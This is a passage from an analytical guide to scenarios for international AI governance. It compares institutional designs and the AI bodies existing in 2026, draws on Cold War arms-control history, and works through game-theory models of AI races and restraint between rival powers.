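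In a **hybrid body**, companies sit beside governments as members. The case for including them is that governments know too little on their own. Chatham House notes that the £100 million Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Regulators without the staff or computers to examine a model have to rely on what its developer tells them. Company members could supply expertise and test results quickly, but they would also help write the rules for their own products. A scenario with a hybrid body therefore also needs to state whether companies vote, advise or merely attend.

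These forms can coexist. A US–China treaty might operate inside a regime complex, and a club might supply the inspectors for a wider agreement.

### One institution or many

The most developed argument about the form of cooperation is over whether to have a central authority or scattered institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) define centralisation as the extent to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues. They looked at trade, climate and other fields for evidence of its benefits and drawbacks.

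The main advantage of centralised governance is power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made common rules the basis of trade, and its influence spread into other fields. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Environmental policy has no such central institution, and some of its measures have undermined others. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are also potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to agree on an amendment to deal with them.

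A sceptic can answer that the WTO was strong because the United States supported it. Cihon and colleagues concede that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund may simply have formalised power that states already had. If so, founding a World AI Organization would not by itself create any power over the United States or China, and a scenario in which governments found an agency and laboratories obey it would also need to explain where the agency's power comes from.

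Centralised governance is also cheaper to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reporting duties, strain the budgets of poorer governments and civil society groups. Every AI institution also has to hire from the same small pool of expensive machine-learning specialists.

International agreements can take more than seven years to negotiate, a very long time in AI, and this counts against intergovernmental cooperation. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In trade, 19 countries needed 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38%. The time needed rose more than elevenfold, while the number of parties rose less than sevenfold. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of size, because the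 Uruguay negotiators also dealt with services, intellectual property and the founding of the WTO.

A central body also gives companies that want to influence the rules a single place to lobby. It may be brittle too, and if it fails, it can discredit later attempts. Defenders of centralisation reply that scattering the institutions may make capture easier, because large companies can afford to send people to every forum while their critics cannot. They add that governments can guard against rigidity by requiring periodic renegotiation or by writing rules that expire unless members renew them.

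The trade-off between breadth and depth is harder to avoid through institutional design. Strict rules deter states from joining, so rules that every state will accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement limited its binding obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's consent. That meant asking less of every country, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues infer that a central AI body would probably have to choose between strong rules and broad membership. If each subject had its own agreement, the major powers might join some even if they would reject a single package.

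Two further effects could be helpful or harmful. One is forum shopping, in which states move an issue to whichever institution suits them. Rich countries moved trade-related intellectual property issues from a UN development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. Campaigners against landmines also switched forums, leaving a stalled UN process and securing a treaty that banned the mines. The other effect is coordination. Scattered institutions sometimes organise themselves, as when many trade agreements came together in the WTO, but that took decades.

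The Carnegie Endowment's paper argues for a regime complex on three grounds. AI governance has to advance on several fronts at once, which favours a division of labour. Membership needs to vary by subject, because some subjects require nearly every state and others are feasible only among a few that share values or can move fast. A regime complex can also make progress through declarations and voluntary norms while treaties remain out of reach.

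A defender of centralisation might reply that the fronts are less separate than they look. Cihon and colleagues point out that rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so institutions that each tried to govern one area would repeatedly overlap. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that dissatisfied states can set up competing institutions to undermine existing ones. It recommends that governments agree on shared principles at the start and include rivals in some of the talks, as Britain did when it invited China to its 2023 AI summit. These steps would help, but they assume some of the political will whose absence made a central body unattainable.

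Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of harm the institutions are meant to prevent. With biased hiring software, an institution that covers half the world prevents roughly half the harm, so a patchwork is useful from the start. With a system that its developers cannot control, one uncovered country may be enough for the harm to occur, because the riskiest developer can move there. Cihon and colleagues note in favour of decentralisation that a regime complex fails completely only if all its parts fail together. This is a reason to expect some of the institutions to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to prevent a harm that requires only one gap in coverage.

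They conclude that a central body could be better than fragmentation if it is well designed and has a manageable mandate, but worse if it is badly designed and governments cannot replace it. They recommend watching whether existing institutions contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own. A scenario writer can use the same three questions to describe a regime complex, which scenarios otherwise tend to present only vaguely.

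### The institutions of late 2026

In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues considered the global governance of AI a regime complex that was heavily decentralised and consisted mostly of soft law. It has since gained several institutions, two of them at the United Nations. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

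The panel has 40 independent experts and first met in March 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report described a problem that any body gathering evidence on AI will face: by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the first Global Dialogue ended in Geneva six days after the report's release, with calls for inclusive governance and a move from abstract ethics to implementation.

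Neither institution can order a government or a company to do anything. The July 2025 draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* also confines both to non-military AI, a narrower subject than their names suggest. The panel can, however, gain credibility. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel has to stay free of political influence and still produce work that governments will accept. He argues that it loses its authority if it gets the balance wrong.

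In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature. The organisation's secretary general called it "an open treaty with a potentially global reach" because states outside Europe may join (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The text, published by the Council of the European Union, requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, but has some choice about how.

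The difference matters for AI because private companies build most frontier systems. The convention therefore has more legal force than the UN bodies but leaves considerable discretion over the most capable models. Signing it does not by itself bind a state. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied a June 2025 proposal that the European Union join. Anyone giving the convention a role in a scenario would need to check which states have since ratified it, and above all whether any hosts a frontier developer.

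The G7, a forum of seven wealthy democracies, relies on voluntary commitments. In 2023 its Hiroshima process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, which had published its own AI principles in 2019, added a reporting framework in February 2025 under which companies describe their practices. GIGA stresses that this reporting is also voluntary. Membership is narrow and the companies report on themselves, but this is the only one of these institutions that regularly gets information directly from developers.

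The newest contribution is China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the signatories and reports that the UN secretary-general attended. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua. The spokesman also spoke of bringing the organisation into actual operation, so it was still being set up.

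WAICO has the structure of a formal organisation. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that its agreement provides for only two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that the Council may set up subsidiary bodies and admit observers. Neither organ is an inspectorate or a court. The reason is WAICO's mandate, which India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, lists as capacity-building, technical standards, interoperability, open-source systems and coordination with the UN. In the view of CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, WAICO treats AI safety and governance as a matter of distributing capability to states that lack it.

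| Institution | Membership | Legal force | Delegated authority | Verification | Enforcement | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members; 40 experts on the panel | No binding rules | Experts assess evidence | None | None | Shared evidence |
| Council of Europe convention | States in Europe and beyond | Binds states that ratify, once in force | Very little | States report on themselves | Left to national law | Protection of rights |
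| G7 and OECD processes | Mostly wealthy states | Voluntary | OECD staff run the reporting | Companies report on themselves | None | Standards |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | A treaty that creates an organisation | Council decides | No inspectorate | No court | Access to AI |

Almost everything in the verification and enforcement columns is at level 1. The institutions of 2026 differ widely in membership and aim, but they all have little power to find out what a laboratory is doing or to stop it. A scenario with verified limits on frontier AI by 2030 therefore needs an account of how a new kind of institution arose. Chatham House thinks that substantive governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating.

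WAICO's existence also doesn't show whether the world is heading for rival blocs. India's World found no Western or strongly Western-aligned country among the founders and expected none to join, which suggests rival blocs. But Magliveras suggests that the UN could involve WAICO as an organisation in preparing the Global Dialogue. If it did, and if Western governments took part as observers, WAICO would look more like part of a regime complex. The founding treaty would be the same in both futures, so a scenario writer should track who attends and whose standards members adopt.

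### Scoring two kinds of strong cooperation

Two hypothetical institutions show what the dimensions add. In one scenario, the United States and China sign a treaty that caps the computing power either may use to train a model. Inspectors from each country visit the other's data centres, and each country may cut off agreed chip sales if it finds a violation. In the other, every UN member attends an annual forum on AI. A panel of experts reports to the forum, and governments describe their policies and adopt a non-binding declaration.

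| Dimension | US–China treaty | Universal UN forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 1: two states | 3: every state |
| Legal force | 3: a precise cap | 1: a declaration |
| Delegated authority | 1: both governments must agree to any decision | 2: experts study and propose |
| Verification | 3: inspectors visit data centres | 1: governments describe their own policies |
| Enforcement | 2: either side can stop chip sales | 1: none |
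| Aim | Collective security | Shared evidence and norms |

A journalist could fairly describe both the treaty and the forum as strong international cooperation, the treaty for its powers and the forum for bringing the whole world together. The scores are ranks, like those on the rivalry scale, so adding them up does not settle which is stronger. The treaty totals 10 and the forum 8, but if membership counts triple, the forum leads 14 to 12.

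If an American laboratory secretly trained a model above the cap, Chinese inspectors might discover it under the treaty, and Beijing could respond by stopping the chip trade. Under the forum, other governments might first hear of it from the press and could only complain at the next meeting. If the laboratory were instead in the Gulf, with imported chips and no connection to either government, the treaty would not apply. The forum would at least include the host state and give its neighbours somewhere to raise the matter, although it could not compel an answer.

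Someone who still wants a single axis can choose the dimension that matters most for the decision and name the end points after it. A ministry worried about losing control of frontier AI might use "no verified limits" and "verified limits in every country able to build frontier AI". Better end points for a development agency would be "a few suppliers decide who gets access" and "an institution with wide membership guarantees access". The text of each scenario then describes the other dimensions. On the ministry's axis, the US–China treaty is near the cooperative end as long as only those two countries can build frontier AI, and moves away from it as other countries learn to do so. The UN forum stays at the uncooperative end however many states attend.

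## Testing whether rivalry and cooperation move together

A writer who plots scenarios on separate axes for rivalry and cooperation, and fills in all four quadrants, assumes that each could happen. The doubtful quadrant combines intense great-power rivalry with strong intergovernmental institutions, since most people would expect rivals to build little together. If intense rivals never build strong institutions and friendlier powers always do, two quadrants are empty and a single axis from conflict to harmony would be enough.

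### The GLOBE exercise

Saz-Carranza and colleagues built the GLOBE scenarios to help officials see which policies on trade, security, climate and finance would hold up in different futures. They assumed that about 90% of the people who will be alive in 2035 had already been born, that digital technology would keep spreading, and that the climate would keep warming until at least 2050.

The team then arranged a dozen uncertainties under four headings. The international ones were superpower dynamics and intergovernmental dynamics. The national ones included the structure of the economy and the expansion of government, the corporate ones included digital and manufacturing technology, and the social ones included privacy protection and climate action. The team revised the list as it consulted experts and officials, for instance dropping cultural affinities between countries and adding government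 expansion.

The researchers first combined the end points of the international uncertainties, then added the other headings one at a time, discarding combinations they judged incompatible, such as a superpower split with fluid relations among governments. They state this rule without arguing for it. Because the international pair came first, it limited everything they added afterwards, and they ended with four worlds.

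| World in 2035 | Relations between the powers | Global governance | World Trade Organization | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Hostile American and Chinese spheres, whose top officials have not met since 2025 | Regressive: small, informal groups inside each bloc | Collapses, and each bloc sets up its own trade body | Division ties its hands |
| Shifting | Unstable alliances, with bitter disputes between North and South | Disjointed: short-lived groups for single issues | Cannot settle disputes and mainly helps emerging economies build trade capacity | Unreformed and deadlocked |
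| Rising | Good relations, with large companies and megacities gaining influence | Incremental: a modest revival, with more private regulation | Modest reform, with major players still dominant | Works again, but remains unrepresentative |
| Flowing | Several powers, none dominant, after a long improvement between Washington and Beijing | Transformational: more inclusive institutions and stronger regions | Full reform, including rules on state-owned enterprises | Members use the veto much less and agree that reform is needed |

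The exercise's funder had supplied the words "regressive", "disjointed", "incremental" and "transformational" in advance to describe the governance it expected. The team kept them in mind while writing. The words run roughly from worse to better, and a future in which enemies run effective institutions together has no obvious place among them. The funder may therefore have helped to keep that future out of the scenarios, whether or not the team found it plausible.

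In Rising and Flowing, the powers have good relations and institutions work, while Drifting has hostile powers and ineffective institutions. In Shifting, institutions are weak even though the world never settled into two camps. Institutions can therefore fail without a superpower split, but no scenario shows them succeeding during one.

The Drifting world has other exceptions besides the agreement on large technology companies. The IAEA survives, as does the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, although nobody reduces existing stockpiles any further. The rule makes sense for "fluid" relations, meaning easy dealings among governments on most subjects, but planners working on AI usually need to know whether two hostile governments could keep a single agreement on one subject.

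### Agreements between enemies

The Cold War offers the best evidence on that narrower question, starting with a failed attempt at cooperation. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity. States that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The Security Council never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

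Later agreements required much less. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and ten months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had argued for years about inspectors, and they avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

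The NPT followed in 1968, while American troops in Vietnam were fighting forces that Moscow armed. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them, and the other members agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their civilian nuclear plants. In May 1972, President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours and signed two agreements in Moscow with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. One limited each country to two missile-defence sites, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

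The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, observes in a January 2026 brief that many nuclear agreements came amid intense distrust and even active conflict between the powers. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by Colgan and Miller, reports that both superpowers gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with their allies. Soon afterwards they worked together to create the IAEA, which would place safeguards on such help. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* adds that the two countries shared sensitive intelligence about proliferation and met regularly to discuss it, and that senior officials on each side regarded the other as a genuine partner on the subject.

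These cases disprove a strict version of the GLOBE rule but are consistent with a looser one. The test ban followed a scare for both governments, and the 1972 agreements were made during détente, when relations were improving despite the war in Vietnam. The agreements also left much of the competition unrestricted. The 1972 freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so both sides kept fitting several warheads to each missile. On the dimensions used earlier to compare institutions, the 1972 agreements had precise duties and real verification but only two members and no authority above them. The Baruch Plan, which failed, would have needed such an authority.

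The NPT is the strongest counterexample to the idea that enemies cannot build large institutions, since nearly every state eventually joined. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain it as a cartel. They argue that the superpowers colluded to coerce states that held out because the spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted both superpowers' alliances, and that this was feasible only because most other states complied voluntarily as part of a wider bargain. Coe and Vaynman found support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that did not join or comply with the treaty. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, likewise shows how superpowers can build a regime with many members by combining threats and bribes, offered to one state at a time.

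If the cartel account is right, the two superpowers cooperated partly to preserve their dominance. An equivalent for AI would be a joint American and Chinese effort to prevent other countries from acquiring frontier AI. Such an effort could have strong enforcement and wide membership without slowing either leader, so it would do little to reduce the risk of an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. Other states would also resent it, just as they complained of "superpower collusion" during the Cold War.

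Historians disagree about the cause. In a review published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider setting. He gives more weight to Soviet worries about a nuclear-armed West Germany and to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other. On that view, cooperation depended on a rough balance of power, which might not exist in AI. It may also have depended on there being only two superpowers. Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* concludes that suppliers of nuclear technology find it harder to cooperate when competition among several great powers intensifies.

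An institution also has to last, but of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Some ended because their members went to war, others because their treaties expired, their money ran out or demand for their services disappeared. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni notes in *What kills international organisations?* that scholars have explained why such bodies are created far more fully than why they end, so how much rivalry shortens their lives is still quite uncertain.

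*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* uses data from 1815 to 2014 and finds that the exit of a single member generally does not end an organisation, although the risk rises with the share of members leaving. Organisations also tended to survive when the dominant state in a region left, and many such states came back, often after reforms. A scenario in which an AI body collapses after the United States or China leaves therefore needs a further reason for the collapse. However, the body's survival may matter little if the country that left is home to most of the laboratories the body was meant to oversee.

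### Fear and relative gains

One reason rivalry should usually make cooperation harder is the security dilemma, in which each state's arming prompts the others to arm. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cites Robert Jervis's 1978 account of it. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. An AI system that finds flaws in software, for example, can help a government repair its own networks or break into a rival's. Institutions can ease this kind of rivalry, because inspections and regular reports help each side judge what the other is preparing. Cooperation may therefore reduce hostility as well as depend on its absence.

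The other idea is relative gains. A government that cares about its position may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits its rival more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this by defining a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive "rivalry coefficient".

Suppose a technology-sharing deal would add 10 units to American capability and 12 to Chinese capability. If ψ is 0.5 for both, the United States values the deal at 10 − (0.5 × 12) = 4 and China values it at 12 − (0.5 × 10) = 7, so both accept. If ψ is 0.9, the American value falls to 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, and the United States refuses. Both sides accept only if the smaller gain divided by the larger one exceeds ψ. As ψ approaches 1, the gains have to be nearly equal, and at 1 or above, no deal that only adds to capability is acceptable to both.

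The same paper concludes that two such states would do as little alignment work as possible, since a state that pauses for safety falls behind if the other keeps going. But the formula contains only capabilities. It leaves out disasters that would hurt both states because the paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. Two governments with ψ at 1 could still both want an agreement that slowed them equally and made a shared disaster less likely. The test ban was roughly this kind of agreement, so a useful model has to include the possibility of shared disaster.

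### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

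A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team does not care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *g*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. Its choice of safety level can be derived in three steps.

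1. If the laggard stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard's expected value is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*. It then wins, and its expected value is just below *s* − *g*.
3. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *g*. This simplifies to *s* ≤ *g*/*e*.

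The leader therefore chooses *s* = min(1, *g*/*e*), which matches the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but this would give it no more than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it gets by staying behind. If enmity doubles to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

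| Leader's safety level | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gap 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gap 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

If the teams choose at the same time, the game also has less safe equilibria, where neither team would gain by changing its choice alone. Both teams do better at the level the formula gives, so that level is best read as the safest outcome that competition allows.

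The gap between the teams matters as much as their enmity. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions if there is any enmity between them. This seems to conflict with Nuti's view that parity brought the superpowers together, but the two kinds of parity differ. By the late 1960s each superpower already had weapons that could destroy the other, and neither could win by arriving first, while the teams in the model are competing for a single prize.

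Armstrong and colleagues think governments could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects. They also suggest the teams could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow. The model shows how enmity would affect such an agreement, for example when both teams promise total safety and the gap is 0.3, so that the leader still wins.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
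|---|---|---|
| Leader's value, without and with the agreement | 0.6 and 1 | 0.3 and 1 |
| Laggard's value, without and with the agreement | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Laggard's value if it cheats and wins | Just under 0.7 | Just under 0.7 |
| Laggard's gain from cheating | About 0.2 | About 0.7 |

Greater enmity makes the agreement more valuable to the leader but gives the laggard less reason to sign and more reason to cheat. At an enmity of 1, the laggard gains nothing from safety alone, so the leader would have to offer something else. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study an exchange in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is of certain sizes.

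The model is limited to a single race with one prize and no institutions, in which every team feels the same enmity towards every other and only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found more restraint in a different model. A laggard that is weak, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, does not deploy a dangerous technology unless it catches up.

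Enmity in the model measures how bad losing is compared with how bad a disaster would be, so it also differs from hostility. Suppose a government values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100. Losing is 100 worse than winning and a disaster is 200 worse, so its enmity is 0.5. If scientists persuade it that a disaster would be as bad as −900, its enmity falls to 100/1,000 = 0.1, although it likes its rival no better. With a gap of 0.3, the leader would then take every precaution. A writer who puts rivalry on an axis should therefore record fear of a disaster separately, because it can make equally hostile governments behave differently.

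### When restraint is stable

RAND's recent models centre on comparing the prize for developing AGI first with the danger of racing to it. Abraham and colleagues suppose that two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and receives a benefit, *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, *c*, from dangers such as loss of control.

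A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the outcome depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 12.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 10 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
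| One accelerates alone | 72 for that country, 48 for the other | 62 for that country, 38 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 50 each |

At a shared cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise of restraint is likely to fail. At a shared cost of 20, neither gains by accelerating alone, so restraint is stable once both have chosen it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still bears the shared cost and is less likely to be first. The countries then have a coordination problem, and each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification and add that both governments have to share a view of the danger.

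They also consider repeated choices, where in each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p* and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when *p* is high, because the countries can expect to earn those returns for longer. It also helps if steady development yields higher returns in the meantime than a race, and if a country that cheats can expect the other to race permanently in response. Governments that think AGI is only a year away have less to lose from that punishment. Two rivals that keep an agreement while AGI looks distant might therefore abandon it once AGI looks close.

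Root (2026) is less hopeful in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root first models a single round in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the United States and China sabotage each other instead. The competition gets worse when Root adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes or weapons that a breakthrough might produce. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can support restraint, so a scenario writer cannot assume that a long relationship will calm the two powers. Root does find that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment, if they accumulate, could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation, which is also where the superpowers cooperated most during the Cold War.

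Other researchers find a similar dividing line with different methods. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for those that race. Both pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less than a rival's victory, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, they may face a coordination problem like the one in the RAND report, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. This last outcome is hard to place on a cooperation axis because one side holds back without any agreement.

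*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. When it is high, only "pacing" lasts, in which the leading firm slows down to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels, the same conditions support both racing and pacing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, two worlds with the same rivalry and the same technology could differ in whether the powers cooperate, so a scenario writer can justify putting rivalry and cooperation on separate axes.

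How dangerous a race is for its winner remains disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), assign 5 units of value to each country if neither races, and only 3 to a country that races while the other holds back. On those numbers, a government that expects restraint from its rival has no reason to race. But the numbers are assumptions, and a government that expects to control its AI would not accept them. Danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate, but a race reduces the time and trust they have for doing so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race in which both sides put enormous value on being first would make it much harder for them to cooperate on safety research.

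Institutions that monitor AI could also have mixed effects. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1. With enmity at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 42% if both teams know who is ahead, and zero if neither knows even its own capability. With enmity at 1, the figures are 67% and 50%. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where learning about capabilities can calm rivals who are far apart or alarm those who are close.

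Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They studied a different kind of information from Armstrong and colleagues: how quickly each side can see that the other has sped up, rather than what happens when teams learn their positions in the race. An inspectorate that confirmed compliance with a limit, without publishing a ranking of capabilities, might provide the useful information and less of the harmful kind.

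### Probabilities for the four quadrants

The evidence supports a link between rivalry and cooperation, but it does not show that one always excludes the other. An analyst can express this link with conditional probabilities. As an illustration, not an estimate, intense rivalry might have a probability of 0.7 and strong institutions a probability of 0.3, which makes mild rivalry 0.3 and weak institutions 0.7.

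If rivalry and cooperation are independent, each quadrant's probability is the product of its two probabilities. For example, the probability of intense rivalry with weak institutions is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and that of mild rivalry with strong institutions is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Now suppose that the totals stay the same, but strong institutions have only a 0.15 chance under intense rivalry. The probability of intense rivalry with strong institutions is then 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, and that of intense rivalry with weak institutions is 0.7 − 0.105 = 0.595. Strong institutions must still total 0.3, so mild rivalry with strong institutions gets 0.3 − 0.105 = 0.195. Mild rivalry also totals 0.3, which leaves 0.3 − 0.195 = 0.105 for mild rivalry with weak institutions.

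| Quadrant | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry, weak institutions | 0.49 | 0.595 |
| Intense rivalry, strong institutions | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Mild rivalry, weak institutions | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| Mild rivalry, strong institutions | 0.09 | 0.195 |

The correlation between intense rivalry and strong institutions is −0.5, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 means the two never occur together. This is the linked probability of both occurring minus the independent probability (0.105 − 0.21 = −0.105), divided by the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.21.

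The link more than doubles the probability of mild rivalry with strong institutions and halves that of intense rivalry with strong institutions. It also changes what an analyst should infer if governments create a strong AI institution. The chance that they are still intense rivals is 70% (0.21/0.3) if rivalry and cooperation are independent, but 35% (0.105/0.3) with the link.

Even with the link between rivalry and cooperation, enemies with strong institutions have a probability of about one in ten, too high to leave out of a scenario set whose users might have to negotiate in such a world. Applying the GLOBE rule strictly would set that probability to zero. Because strong institutions and mild rivalry each have a total probability of 0.3, they would then always occur together, and mild rivalry with weak institutions would also have a probability of zero. The correlation between rivalry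 and cooperation would be −1, so the position on one axis would determine the position on the other. GLOBE's own Shifting world, in which institutions fail without a superpower split, would be impossible. Keeping both that world and the rule requires making strong institutions less likely than mild rivalry.

These results depend most on the figure of 0.15, which has the least evidence behind it. At 0.05 the quadrant's probability falls to 0.035, and at 0.25 it rises to 0.175. An analyst could ask experts for a range and how a treaty or conflict would change it, but would first have to define a strong institution. Under intense rivalry, a narrow agreement that each side checks with its own satellites is far more likely than an authority that can overrule both.

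## Combining the uncertainties into a set of scenarios

After defining rivalry and cooperation, an analyst has to combine them with any other important factors into a few usable scenarios. A dozen factors with two outcomes each allow 4,096 combinations, too many to write up or read. Every method of building a set of scenarios therefore involves discarding combinations, and the methods differ in what the analyst has to judge before discarding one.

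### The two-by-two grid

A grid discards the most factors, because it keeps only two. *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development* (2010) shows how a team builds one. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funds development work, and Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy, asked how technology might affect resilience and fair growth in poorer countries over the following 15 to 20 years.

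The team interviewed foundation staff, grantees and outside experts to identify forces that might matter. It set aside those it considered settled, such as population growth and the emergence of a world with several major powers. It narrowed the rest to 15 uncertainties, each with two opposed end points, and presented them at a workshop. The participants chose two that they judged both highly important and highly uncertain. For each of the four combinations of end points, writers then produced a story, a timeline of headlines and an account of one person's day.

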